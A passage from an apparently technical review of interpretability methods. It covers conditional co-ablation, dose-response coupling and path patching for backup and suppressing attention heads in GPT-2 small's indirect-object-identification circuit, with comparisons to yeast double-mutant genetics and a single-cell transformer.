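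The evidence for joint computation here comes from the attention patterns, not the ablation scores, which fit many arrangements. Grouping the heads also hides differences between pairs. Head 10.7 can read the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9, but not that of 10.0, which is in the same layer. Any interaction between 10.0 and 10.7 must therefore happen later, for instance in 11.10, which can read both. Calling all five heads one "cooperative" group would misstate the direction of the effect and, for 10.0 and 10.7, how the heads are connected.

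### Conditional co-ablation

Researchers can also use interactions to search for unknown backups. In conditional co-ablation, Gong and colleagues start with a set S of heads that the experimenter already considers important, and look for other heads whose ablation matters more when S is also ablated.

For the IOI circuit, S is the three name movers, which leaves 141 candidates. The method has four steps:

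1. Run the intact model and record its logits, z₀.
2. Ablate each candidate *u* alone. The change in the logits is δ(u) = z₀ − z(u).
3. Ablate S and record the new logits, z(S).
4. Ablate each candidate together with S. The further change is δ(u | S) = z(S) − z(S and u).

The score is the growth in the size of the candidate's effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(\delta(u \mid S)\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(\delta(u)\big), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average of } v^\top F v$$

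F is the Fisher matrix from the discussion of KL divergence, always computed from the intact model's probabilities. A head that matters equally in both states scores zero, however important it is. A suppressing head whose effect shrinks should score below zero, so this score can separate backups from suppressors where the damage interaction can't.

The method takes 284 conditions and captures interactions of every order between the candidate and S. Adding up the candidate's separate interactions with each name mover takes twice as many conditions and does nearly as well, so most of the signal is in the pairwise interactions.

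### Why a dormant backup is invisible in the intact model

Gong and colleagues prove that scores based on one head at a time in the intact model can miss a backup completely. Let *q* be 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are gone. The right answer's support in the logits is

$$q + (1 - q)\,b$$

where *b* is the backup's output, equal to 1 normally and 0 when ablated. A second head, *n*, also has an output of 1, but the formula doesn't use it.

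In the intact model *q* = 1, so the support is 1 whatever *b* is, and ablating the backup changes nothing. The derivative of the support with respect to *b*, 1 − *q*, is also zero. Ablating *n* or slightly changing its output has no effect either, so no score based on a head's activation, gradient or separate ablation can distinguish the backup from *n*. After the main heads are removed, the support equals *b*, so ablating the backup reduces the support from 1 to 0, while ablating *n* still changes nothing.

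The backup heads in GPT-2 small are less dormant than the proof allows. In the intact model, the eight known backups together add 0.57 to the logit difference, and removing the name movers raises this to 1.68. The backups can also be found without removing any heads. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output follows the name movers' across prompts finds them almost as well as conditional co-ablation does. So does looking for heads that attend from the final "to" to "Mary", though this requires knowing what to look for.

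### How well the method finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking against the eight backup heads Wang and colleagues had listed. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking averages 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| What the ranking uses | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Damage from ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
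| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of each head's effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in that effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Similarity to the name movers' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the intact model with the damaged one, because looking only at the damaged model mixes backups with heads that were important all along. A gradient-based score also reached 0.938 when its value in the intact model was subtracted from its value after the name movers were removed, so the result doesn't depend on one particular measure.

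An AUC of 0.941 can make the method look more precise than it is, because with only 8 backups among 141 candidates, a few false positives at the top of the ranking barely lower it. Four of the method's top eight heads are on the original list of backups, as are six of its top twenty. That is still far better than chance, which would put fewer than one backup in the top eight. Some of the other heads may also be real backups that the original list missed.

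All eight known backups are in the last three layers, so a ranking that just favoured late heads would do well. Conditional co-ablation still reached an AUC of 0.909 when only the heads in those layers were ranked. Layer normalisation does not create the signal either. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisors at their intact values, the AUC rose to 0.983, and the backups kept about four fifths of their growth.

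The test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, which is also what the method does. To address this, Gong and colleagues made a second list without removing anything. They selected heads that attend to the right name and have weights suited to copying it, but contribute little in the intact model. Five heads qualified, three of them from the original list, and the method found them with an AUC of 0.983. The ranking by similar activity again did nearly as well, at 0.955.

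The most informative test removed other heads instead of the name movers. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in how much damage their removal did, how much it changed the logits, and how deep they were in the model. On new prompts, removing these sets identified the backup heads with an average AUC of only 0.40, slightly worse than the 0.50 expected from guessing. Removing the S-inhibition heads, which belong to the same circuit as the name movers, gave 0.69.

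This is the best evidence that interactions carry information about a specific circuit. How much the backups grow in importance depends on which heads are removed. If they became important after any damage to the model, ablating the matched sets would have revealed them too. But two of the eight backups, 9.0 and 9.7, can't be reading the name movers' output. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and in the layer before 10.0, so removing the name movers doesn't change their outputs. Ablating these two backups may have a larger effect once the name movers are gone, but only because of what happens in later components.

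### Freezing the backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether the heads that the method finds produce the repair. They removed the name movers, then fixed the selected heads' outputs at their values from the intact run. The fixed heads still make their normal contribution but cannot respond to the removal, so any further fall in the logit difference measures the repair that depended on their response.

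Freezing the eight known backups lowered the logit difference by 0.57, and freezing the method's top eight heads lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread. The backups' response therefore has a causal effect, but it is only part of the repair. The name movers directly contribute 2.52 to the logit difference, but removing them lowers it by only 0.28, so other components compensate for about 2.24. Freezing the known backups undoes about a quarter of that.

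Much of the rest comes from heads outside the list. When the name movers are removed, the backups' direct contribution rises by about 1.1, and the combined contribution of the remaining 133 heads rises by nearly 1.2, from −0.77 to +0.39. Those 133 include the two suppressing heads, so reduced suppression may account for a large share of the repair.

A set of heads that causes a larger loss when frozen is not necessarily a better set of backups. Freezing a suppressing head can cause a large loss because the head keeps suppressing the right name at full strength when it would otherwise have suppressed it less. Ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution repeatedly put the suppressing head 10.7 in the top eight, and freezing that set caused a loss of 1.62. Freezing the heads chosen by the best gradient-based ranking from the intact model caused a loss of 1.36, though none was a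 known backup.

Gong and colleagues therefore also checked whether removing the selected heads along with the name movers has the same effect as removing the known backups with them. The logit differences were off by 0.99 on average for their method and 1.24 for random heads. They describe the match as close, but the advantage over random heads is modest. The match for the whole output distribution was considerably better than with random heads (a KL of 0.17 against 0.47). They also compared how a circuit without backups and the full model respond to losing the name movers. Adding the method's top eight heads to the circuit roughly halved the gap between the two responses, from 0.47 to 0.24. Simply choosing heads with large effects in the damaged model reduced it further, to 0.18.

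The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. In eleven of twelve tests covering four kinds of heads, the score agreed with the amount of repair measured by freezing, but the average rank correlation across all twelve was only 0.12. The researchers also removed four induction heads in each of eight other models. Removing ten more heads chosen by the method then did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models, but removing the next strongest induction heads instead did at least as much damage in three of them.

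### Compensation as a fixed coupling

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in the preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that the compensating components already respond to the main component in the intact model, and that ablation reveals this existing coupling. The word "backup" suggests instead that these components start responding only when something fails.

A single ablation can't settle this, because it compares only two states. A component that switches on after a failure and one that responds gradually to every change could look the same at both ends. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the disturbance in steps. They take pairs of prompts that ask whether a statement is true, where one statement is true and the other differs only in a false detail. If the main component has activation *a* on one prompt and *a′* on its partner, they set it to

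$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}(a - a')$$

At a dose λ of +1, the component has its normal activation. At 0, its activation is halfway between its values on the two prompts, and at −1 it has its value on the partner prompt.

Every ordinary ablation corresponds to some dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The neutral value is 2, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement. Zero is past the false statement's value, in a range that neither prompt produces. Mean ablation gives a dose close to neutral on average, but the dose varies between prompts. In the IOI circuit, mean ablation put name mover 9.9 outside the normal range on 8% of prompt pairs, and name mover 9.6 on 40%.

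At each dose, they measure a later component's contribution by replacing its activation with the value it takes on the partner prompt under the corresponding disturbance. The contribution E is the resulting fall in the right answer's lead. Their claim is that within the normal range, this contribution follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The constant "own" is what the component contributes at the neutral dose, and γ is its coupling to the main component. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which supports the answer more as the main signal weakens, while one with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

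One neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a fitted constant of −0.015 and a γ of −0.032. It contributes −0.047 in the intact model, which counts against the right answer, −0.015 at the neutral dose, and +0.017 at full reversal. All three values lie on the same line, though an experimenter who saw only the last one might say that the neuron had become a backup.

Ahmad and colleagues applied this to four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then studied 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, which they chose because the weights link them to words such as "true" and "wrong". For 68 of the 81, γ differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The size of γ was also related to how well the main neuron's output lines up with what the later component reads, an alignment they calculated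 from the weights alone.

The figure of 68 counts nonzero slopes, which curved responses can also have, so it does not establish that the responses are linear. Better evidence is that straight lines fitted to three doses predicted two further doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. But quadratic curves through the same three doses predicted the further doses better. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the test shows that the response is smooth, but not that it is linear. Beyond full reversal, most responses level off instead of continuing along the line.

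A repeat of the experiment on the IOI circuit used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the main component and pairs of prompts with the names swapped. Ten heads in layers 10 and 11 can read the outputs of these two name movers.

| Head | Role | γ | Follows the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Suppressing head | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Not on the original backup list | −0.058 | Yes |
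| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Suppressing head | −0.035 | No, curved |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No clear slope |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No clear slope |

Seven of the ten heads follow the line, all as counterweights, and 10.7 has by far the steepest slope. This fits the large interaction between name movers and suppressing heads in the group ablations. Head 11.10 reads the name movers largely through 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 together with the name movers, its curve straightened and its slope nearly quadrupled.

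Across the ten heads, the slope was steeper where the name movers' output aligned with the later head's queries, but there was no such relationship for its keys or values. This agrees with the copy-suppression account, in which the name movers change where later heads attend. With only ten heads, though, the exact classification is sensitive to how the reference values are defined. Under a slightly different definition, all ten slopes were distinguishable from zero.

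### Recruitment or fixed coupling

The two accounts differ mostly in their terms. A model's weights don't change during an ablation, so every head keeps computing the same function of its input. A head is recruited only in the sense that this function is nearly flat over the normal range and rises steeply outside it. Even the perfectly dormant backup in the proof by Gong and colleagues is also a fixed coupling. Its effect is 1 − *q*, which rises in a straight line from zero if the main heads fade out gradually.

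"Counterweight" is a misleading name for a head with negative γ, because the head may slightly support the answer in the intact model and support it more after other heads are ablated. The suppressing heads oppose the right name and the backups mostly don't, so using one label for both hides a difference that matters for understanding the circuit.

What would separate the accounts is the shape of the response close to the intact state. Gong and colleagues have some evidence on this, although they collected it for another purpose. They scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps and measured the known backups:

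| Share of the name movers' output removed | Size of the backups' output (intact = 1) | Damage from also ablating a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 |

Both columns rise in almost equal steps, so on average the backups respond to small losses in the same way as to large ones. This favours a fixed coupling over a switch that turns on after a certain amount of damage, which would have left the first rows flat.

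However, the average over heads and prompts would also rise smoothly if each backup turned on abruptly but at a different point on each prompt. Testing many small doses and plotting each head on each prompt separately would settle the question. Under a fixed coupling, each curve should already slope at the smallest dose, whereas under recruitment it should stay flat and then bend, with the bend outside the range that ordinary prompts produce.

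Head 10.6 would be a good head to test first. Gong and colleagues present it as a clear example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when they set the name movers to zero. Yet it is one of the two heads for which Ahmad and colleagues found no clear slope. The two groups used different replacements and measured different quantities, so their results may not conflict. Either recruitment or an artefact of zero ablation could explain a head that responds to zero ablation but not to changes in the normal range. Running both measurements on the same doses would show whether the head's response is flat in the normal range or the results differ because the measures do.

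### Whether a backup belongs to the circuit

If a head belongs to a circuit whenever it matters to the task, the backup heads qualify even in an undamaged model. Removing all eight while the name movers are still present reduces task performance by 0.350 in Erramilli's measurements and by 0.30 in those of Gong and colleagues.

If the heads have to be connected, the answer depends on the backup head. The six backups in layers 10 and 11 can read the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Backups 9.0 and 9.7 can't read from any of the three name movers, and their outputs combine with the name movers' outputs only in the residual stream and the components after it.

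Joint computation is a stricter requirement, and it should hold in the intact model. A nonzero slope within the normal range is good evidence for it, because the backup's contribution then depends on what the name movers write even when no head is ablated. Four of the six backups that can read the name movers have such a slope, and it is still unclear whether the other two, 10.6 and 10.1, do. If recruitment is the right explanation for those two, they back up the circuit but take no part in its normal computation. Suppressing head 10.7 meets the requirement more clearly than any of the backups, even though removing it improves the score.

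Gong and colleagues would include the backup heads for a different reason. They want a circuit to be complete, meaning that removing some of its heads affects it in the same way as removing those heads from the full model. Even a backup head that does nothing until other heads are removed belongs in a complete circuit, because without it the circuit would fail after a removal that the full model can compensate for.

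## Checks against known wiring

Conditional co-ablation ranked the known backup heads well above most other heads, but backups are only one part of a circuit. To test how well interaction scores recover connections in general, researchers need systems whose wiring they know from another source. These include the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues traced with path patching, and artificial systems with planted interactions. The largest body of evidence comes from yeast, where biologists have deleted genes in pairs for decades.

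### Ten heads from the IOI circuit

Aghilar and colleagues ran all 1,024 subsets of ten IOI heads, made up of three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, and one head each of the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token types. They used these runs to score all 45 pairs of heads for "synergy" and "redundancy". Their "synergy" corresponds to sub-additive damage and their "redundancy" to super-additive damage, and a pair can score on both.

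The table gives their averages for each pair of roles. The column on direct connections comes from the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced.

| Roles | Pairs | Direct connection | Synergy | Redundancy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | Yes | 0.383 | 0.003 | +0.380 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | Yes | 0.282 | 0.000 | +0.282 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | Yes | 0.266 | 0.000 | +0.266 |
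| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | No | 0.200 | 0.039 | +0.161 |
| Previous-token and S-inhibition | 4 | No | 0.132 | 0.003 | +0.129 |
| Two name movers | 3 | No | 0.272 | 0.165 | +0.107 |
| Name mover and S-inhibition | 12 | Yes | 0.203 | 0.166 | +0.037 |
| Induction and name mover | 3 | No | 0.201 | 0.203 | −0.002 |
| Name mover and previous-token | 3 | No | 0.071 | 0.086 | −0.015 |
| Duplicate-token and name mover | 3 | No | 0.118 | 0.149 | −0.031 |
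| Duplicate-token and previous-token | 1 | No | 0.024 | 0.067 | −0.043 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | No | 0.000 | 0.226 | −0.226 |

The scores carry some information about the wiring. The three highest differences all belong to directly connected roles, and they have the sign expected when one head makes another useful. Synergy averages 0.25 over individual pairs in the connected roles and 0.16 over the remaining pairs. The purely redundant pair also makes sense, because duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 both signal that "John" is a repeat, and either signal can partly replace the other.

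Inferring connections from the score would lead to serious mistakes. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention, which is the best-established joint computation in the circuit, yet this pair of roles ranks seventh of twelve. Pairs of name movers rank higher, even though they work in parallel. Redundancy doesn't distinguish connected roles from unconnected ones either, because it averages about 0.10 for both.

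The name movers' mixed scores are probably related to the heads that the study left running. The suppressing heads and the backups both respond to the name movers, so the value of adding another name mover depends on how many are already there and how strongly the later heads respond.

Aghilar and colleagues predicted that heads with the same role would be mostly redundant and heads in a chain mostly synergistic, and they report that both predictions hold. Their averages contradict the first, since both the name movers and the S-inhibition heads show more synergy than redundancy among themselves. They also name heads 5.5 and 7.3 as the most synergistic pair, with a difference of 0.193, which can't be right if the four pairs of that type average 0.380.

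In one context, adding head 9.6 lowers the logit difference by 1.214. Aghilar and colleagues call this consistent with the head's known role as a backup or "anti-name-mover", but Wang and colleagues list 9.6 as one of the three main name movers. The result therefore disagrees with the known circuit and shouldn't count as support for the method.

### What changes with 26 heads

Aghilar and colleagues then repeated the analysis with 26 heads. The pairing of induction and S-inhibition heads still ranked first, with a difference of +0.430. Name movers and S-inhibition heads rose from seventh to second (+0.309), which fits the circuit much better. But duplicate-token and S-inhibition heads, which are also directly connected, fell from third to eighth (+0.058). Duplicate-token and induction heads were no longer purely redundant, with an average synergy of 0.198 and redundancy of 0.244 over twelve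 pairs. Pairs of name movers became slightly more redundant than synergistic, as originally predicted.

Some of this change comes from averaging over more heads of each type, and the rest must come from the contexts, which now include ones where the suppressing heads and backups are missing. Either way, the order of the connections depends on which heads the experimenter chooses to study.

Induction heads and name movers, which connect only through the S-inhibition heads, ranked third (+0.190). This is expected in a chain, because if the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads and those depend on the induction heads, removing an induction head also changes what a name mover contributes. The score can't show how many steps lie between two heads.

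The difference for suppressing heads and S-inhibition heads was −0.877, more than twice the size of any difference in the ten-head study. The S-inhibition heads support the right name and the suppressing heads oppose it, so neither could stand in for the other. Aghilar and colleagues call this redundancy, but the difference has the same sign for suppressors as for substitutes.

### Heads from outside the circuit

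The ten-head study can't measure false positives, because all ten heads came from the known circuit. A method that found synergy between any two heads that matter to the task might look successful on these ten, but in a search of the whole model it would connect unrelated heads.

The 26-head study provides a small, accidental test of the score, because its list includes heads 5.6, 11.3 and 11.6 in place of 9.7, 10.2 and 11.9 from the circuit of Wang and colleagues. Head 5.6, which Aghilar and colleagues label a previous-token head, has a synergistic part of 0.369. This is higher than the values for three heads that belong to the circuit: previous-token head 2.2 (0.201) and backup heads 9.0 (0.097) and 10.1 (0.258). Head 11.6 scores 0.522, though it may be a real backup that the original list missed, since Ahmad and colleagues found that it responds to the name movers in the same way as several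 backups. Three heads are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they give no sign that the score ranks heads outside the circuit lowest.

A proper test would add heads from the 118 outside the circuit, matched to the circuit heads by layer and by the damage from ablating each one alone. Repeating the full analysis with ten extra heads would take about two weeks on one CPU, because the original took about 21 minutes and twenty heads have 1,024 times as many subsets as ten. Measuring pairwise interactions only in the intact model would need just 211 conditions, and would show whether connected pairs stand out there, which is the more important question.

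### Planted interactions

In an artificial system, the experimenter knows every interaction and can count misses and false alarms exactly. Erramilli built one with 64 candidate components. The response to an intervention has the form

$$y = \sum_i a_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} a_i a_j \Gamma_{ij} + \text{error}$$

where *a* records how strongly each component is changed, *x* holds the separate effects and Γ holds the pair effects. With 64 components there are 2,016 pairs and therefore 2,080 possible terms. Erramilli made only four of them nonzero: two separate effects, one pair whose members do nothing individually, and one pair that imitates redundancy or self-repair.

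The search method, orthogonal matching pursuit, adds one term at a time, choosing the one that best accounts for the remaining error. It needed 64 measurements at the smaller of two intervention sizes, and 72 at the larger, to explain at least 95% of the variance on new interventions and find at least 99% of the planted pairs, averaged over trials. Testing every pair separately would have taken 2,016 measurements. Methods without pair terms explained less than half of the variance even with 256 measurements, because no choice of separate effects can reproduce a product.

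Finding the right pairs was easier than estimating their strength, so an experimenter may identify an interacting pair correctly and still badly misjudge the size of its effect. With 96 measurements at the smaller intervention size, predictions stayed accurate until the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.01, while the search still found the pairs at 0.05. At the larger size, the corresponding levels were 0.05 and 0.2.

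Erramilli also added a component that had no effect but was always changed together with one that did. Both explained the measured response equally well, so the search could pick the wrong one. Testing the candidates on new interventions that varied the two components independently removed the false positive. More data from the original design would not have helped.

Pairs can be confused in the same way. If components *i* and *j* are either both changed or both left alone, and *a* is always 0 or 1, then

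$$a_i a_j = a_i = a_j$$

and the data can't separate the pair's effect from either component's own effect. Erramilli's test didn't include a false pair that imitates a true one, which he describes as a harder case for future work.

This is good evidence that a small number of well-designed measurements can find interactions when few interactions exist, but it is weaker evidence about circuits. Only 0.2% of the possible terms in the planted system were nonzero, whereas all twelve role pairs in the IOI study showed some interaction in at least one context. More importantly, the planted system has no wiring apart from its interactions. Both the redundant pair and the other pair count as correct answers, so success doesn't mean that the method can distinguish heads that substitute for each other from heads that use each other's output.

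### Features of a single-cell model

Biology offers labels that don't come from ablation. Geneformer is a transformer trained on records of which genes are active in individual cells. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated this model's features instead of its attention heads. Each feature is a direction in the residual stream found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the stream as a sum of a few active directions. Databases of gene function suggest which biological pathway, such as cell division, each feature corresponds to.

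An earlier experiment by the same author ablated 20 pairs of features from the same pathway. All 20 were sub-additive, and the median ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the separate effects was 0.74. The new study ablated eight groups of three features. Seven groups came from a single pathway each and had an average pairwise ratio of 0.75. The eighth combined cell division with the response to DNA damage, and its pairwise ratio was 0.74. The ratio did not distinguish features that shared a pathway from features that didn't, though one mixed group is weak evidence, especially since damaged DNA is known to stop cells from dividing.

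Kendiukhov interprets the low ratios as massive redundancy and concludes that the model contains no gates that require several features at once. The two-head arrangements discussed earlier suggest the opposite. A gate that needs both inputs has a ratio of 0.5, and a chain also has a ratio below 1, whereas two features that can replace each other have a ratio above 1.

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) gives separate evidence that features in one pathway form chains. Ablating a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 strongly weakened a similar feature in layer 5, and ablating either feature weakened a cell-division feature in layer 17. The groups of three also took their features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so an earlier feature could always feed a later one.

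The way the study calculates its ratio also favours sub-additivity. For three features it is

$$R_{ABC} = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}$$

where each *d* is the standardised change in a later feature. If the three effects simply add, R can never exceed 1, and it falls below 1 whenever they have different signs. In the circuit-tracing study, about 80% of the recorded effects were decreases and 20% were increases. If the signs were independent, 48% of the groups of three would mix them. The study found sub-additive effects in 94.1% of 5,000 cases, so mixed signs probably don't explain everything.

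A floor on feature strength could explain more of the sub-additivity, because the autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features at each position and sets the others to zero. If ablating one feature pushes a later feature out of the top 32, a second ablation can't reduce the later feature any further, even if the two effects on the residual stream add exactly. Recording the later feature's strength before the cutoff would show how much of the sub-additivity the cutoff causes.

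### Ranking heads by informational synergy

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* starts from recorded activity and uses ablation only as a check. The researchers had several language models write 100-token responses and recorded the size of each head's output at every token. They ranked the heads using each head's average synergy and redundancy with all the other heads.

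Ablating units in order of this ranking, starting with the most synergistic, changed the output more than ablating them in random order. This held in all four models tested. The units were attention heads in three of the models and expert modules, which the model activates selectively, in the fourth. In a second experiment, the researchers added random noise to the weights of some of the heads. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic quarter of the heads, less when it was in random heads, and least when it was in the most redundant heads.

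A ranking that finds important heads from recordings alone is useful, but it can't identify connections, because averaging each head's synergy over its partners hides which heads belong together. For example, four heads might form two separate pairs, with high synergy within each pair and none between pairs. They could get the same scores as four heads that are all moderately synergistic with one another.

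Layer position may also explain some of the effect. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while a random selection includes heads from every layer. If middle layers are more important, any ranking that favours them would do well. Comparing synergistic heads with other heads from the same layers would control for this.

The study also uses the pairwise scores to build a network in which each link is the synergy between two heads. It finds that the network has short paths, which it interprets as efficient communication. But two heads in the same layer can have a strong link even though neither can receive input from the other. The measurements also use only the size of each output, so two heads can appear closely related even if they write to directions that no later component combines. The models' weights would give an independent list of possible connections to compare with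 the network.

### Pairs of genes in yeast

Geneticists have used the logic of joint ablation on a much larger scale. They delete two genes from a yeast cell and compare its growth with the growth they would expect from the effects of each single deletion. In the extreme case, called synthetic lethality, the cell survives either deletion alone but dies from both, which is the OR pattern.

The two standard explanations are that the genes belong to parallel pathways that can each do the same essential job, or that they belong to a single pathway that still works after losing one gene but not both. Deciding between them takes other evidence, such as which proteins bind to each other.

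Kelley and Ideker (2005), in *Systematic interpretation of genetic interactions using protein networks*, combined more than 4,800 known genetic interactions in yeast with maps of physical contacts. They connected 1,922 of the interactions, about 40%, to one of the two explanations. Pairs of parallel pathways better explained the interactions found in systematic screens. The remaining 60% fitted neither explanation, no doubt partly because the maps were incomplete in 2005.

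In a later and far larger map, *The Genetic Landscape of a Cell*, Costanzo, Baryshnikova and colleagues (2010) tested 5.4 million gene pairs and found that the great majority of interactions, both positive and negative, fell between pathways and protein complexes, not within them. For *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) built more than 23 million double mutants. They found about 550,000 negative interactions, in which the cells grew worse than expected, and about 350,000 positive ones. The negative interactions tended to connect genes with related functions. Many of the positive ones reflected general regulation, so a positive sign, though associated with a shared pathway, was a poor guide to shared function.

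As in the toy arrangements, a strong joint effect here often indicates two routes to the same outcome. To group genes, yeast geneticists therefore rely less on individual interactions and more on comparing profiles, which list each gene's interactions with all other genes. Two genes in the same pathway tend to have similar profiles whether or not they interact strongly with each other, because losing either one disables the same pathway.

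Attention heads could also be grouped by their interactions. A search of all pairs in GPT-2 small gives each head a profile of its interactions with the other 143 heads, and we could use the IOI circuit to check whether heads in one chain have similar profiles. Even if they do, the method might also group heads that do the same job in parallel, since those would tend to interact with the same partners too.

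### Where genes and heads differ

The expected result for two deletions is usually not a sum. If *f* is growth relative to a normal cell, geneticists multiply the separate values and define the interaction as

$$\varepsilon = f_{AB} - f_A f_B$$

With damage defined as 1 − *f*, the damage interaction is −ε − D(A)D(B), so the two measures can lead to different labels for the same pair. If the single mutants grow at 0.8 and 0.7 of the normal rate and the double mutant at 0.53, then ε is −0.03, meaning the double mutant grows more slowly than expected. But the joint damage is 0.47 and the separate damages add up to 0.50, so the damage is sub-additive. The labels usually match for strong interactions but may differ for weak ones.

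Geneticists also can't delete an essential gene, because the cell would die, so they use mutations that only weaken it. This can reverse the sign of the interaction between genes in one pathway. Suppose each of two steps, when weakened, passes on 70% of the normal flow, and the cell needs at least half. Weakening one step leaves 70% and does no harm, but weakening both leaves 49% and kills the cell. The damage is super-additive, whereas removing the steps completely would have made it sub-additive. Weakening attention heads instead of removing them could have the same effect, so a comparison with yeast should distinguish full deletions from mutations that only weaken a gene.

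A mutant strain can also adjust the activity of its other genes over many generations, whereas a model's weights stay fixed during an ablation and all of its compensation happens within a single run.

The most important difference is that biologists can detect directly that two proteins bind, without deleting either gene, while heads have no comparable physical contact to detect. The weights show only which connections are possible, so finding out whether the model uses one on a given prompt requires intervening on that connection.

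## Testing whether one head uses another's output

Path patching is the most direct way to intervene on a single connection. Wang and colleagues developed it for the IOI circuit and used it to show that the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries.

### Path patching on one connection

Take S-inhibition head 8.6 as the sender and the query of name mover 9.9 at the final "to" as the receiver. The method needs two texts. One is an ordinary IOI sentence. The other uses the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in it, so 8.6 has no repeated name to report. The procedure takes four runs:

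1. Run the new sentence and store the output of 8.6.
2. Run the original sentence and store the outputs of all the heads and the logit difference.
3. Run the original sentence again, but give 8.6 its output from step 1 and hold every other head at its output from step 2. The MLPs and layer normalisations recompute as usual. Record the query that 9.9 would now compute at the final "to".
4. Run the original sentence once more and change only the query of 9.9, replacing it with the recorded one. Everything after 9.9 recomputes. Read off the logit difference and compare it with the one from step 2.

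In step 4, head 8.6 still writes its normal output, and everything that reads this output, except 9.9's query, receives it unchanged. Any change in the answer must therefore start with 9.9's query.

Step 3 holds the other heads fixed so that one head can't influence another through a third. Gong and colleagues did the same to stop backup heads from responding. Fixing the other heads makes no difference for 8.6 and 9.9, which are in adjacent layers with no head between them, but S-inhibition head 7.3 could also affect 9.9 through a head in layer 8. The MLPs are still recomputed, so a connection that is "direct" in this sense can run through an MLP.

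Wang and colleagues used the queries of all three name movers as receivers and tried the heads one by one as senders, averaging over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Patching each of four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) significantly reduced the logit difference, and these became the S-inhibition group. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", as expected if these heads direct the name movers' attention away from the repeated name.

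To find out what the S-inhibition heads communicate, they replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that changed the name, the position of its first occurrence, or both. A simple formula fits the results with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

P is 1 if the heads' output encodes the right position and −1 if it encodes the wrong one. T is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position matters more than twice as much as the name.

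The position signal comes from the induction and duplicate-token heads, earlier in the circuit. Altering this signal in their outputs lowered the logit difference by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing only the name in those outputs had less than 8% of that effect. These experiments show which information matters, but because they replaced whole outputs, path patching is needed to show which connection carries it.

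A positive result from path patching shows that the receiver depends on what the sender writes on these sentences, with the rest of the model intact. It also shows the direction of the dependence and the channel. This is strong evidence that the two heads compute something jointly, but it doesn't show that the rest of a proposed circuit is right, which causal scrubbing tries to test.

### What joint ablation of these heads would show

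If head 8.6 makes head 9.9 more useful and nothing else responds to the ablations, ablating both should cause less damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone, as in the chain arrangement. But later heads do respond, and many of them also depend on 8.6's output.

Suppose 9.9 adds 2 logits to the right name's lead when 8.6 is present and 1.2 when it is absent. Without compensation, the damage interaction is 1.2 − 2 = −0.8. Now suppose later heads make up 1.7 of the loss when 8.6 is present but only 0.4 when it is absent, because they also depend on 8.6 to pick the right name. Ablating 9.9 then reduces the lead by 0.3 with 8.6 present and by 0.8 with it absent, so the interaction is +0.5. Compensation has changed the sign of the interaction even though 9.9 depends on 8.6 exactly as before.

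Something like this may explain why name movers and S-inhibition heads ranked low in the ten-head study by Aghilar and colleagues. Even a stable interaction score would not show which head influences the other, or whether the influence goes through queries, keys or values.

### What path patching can miss

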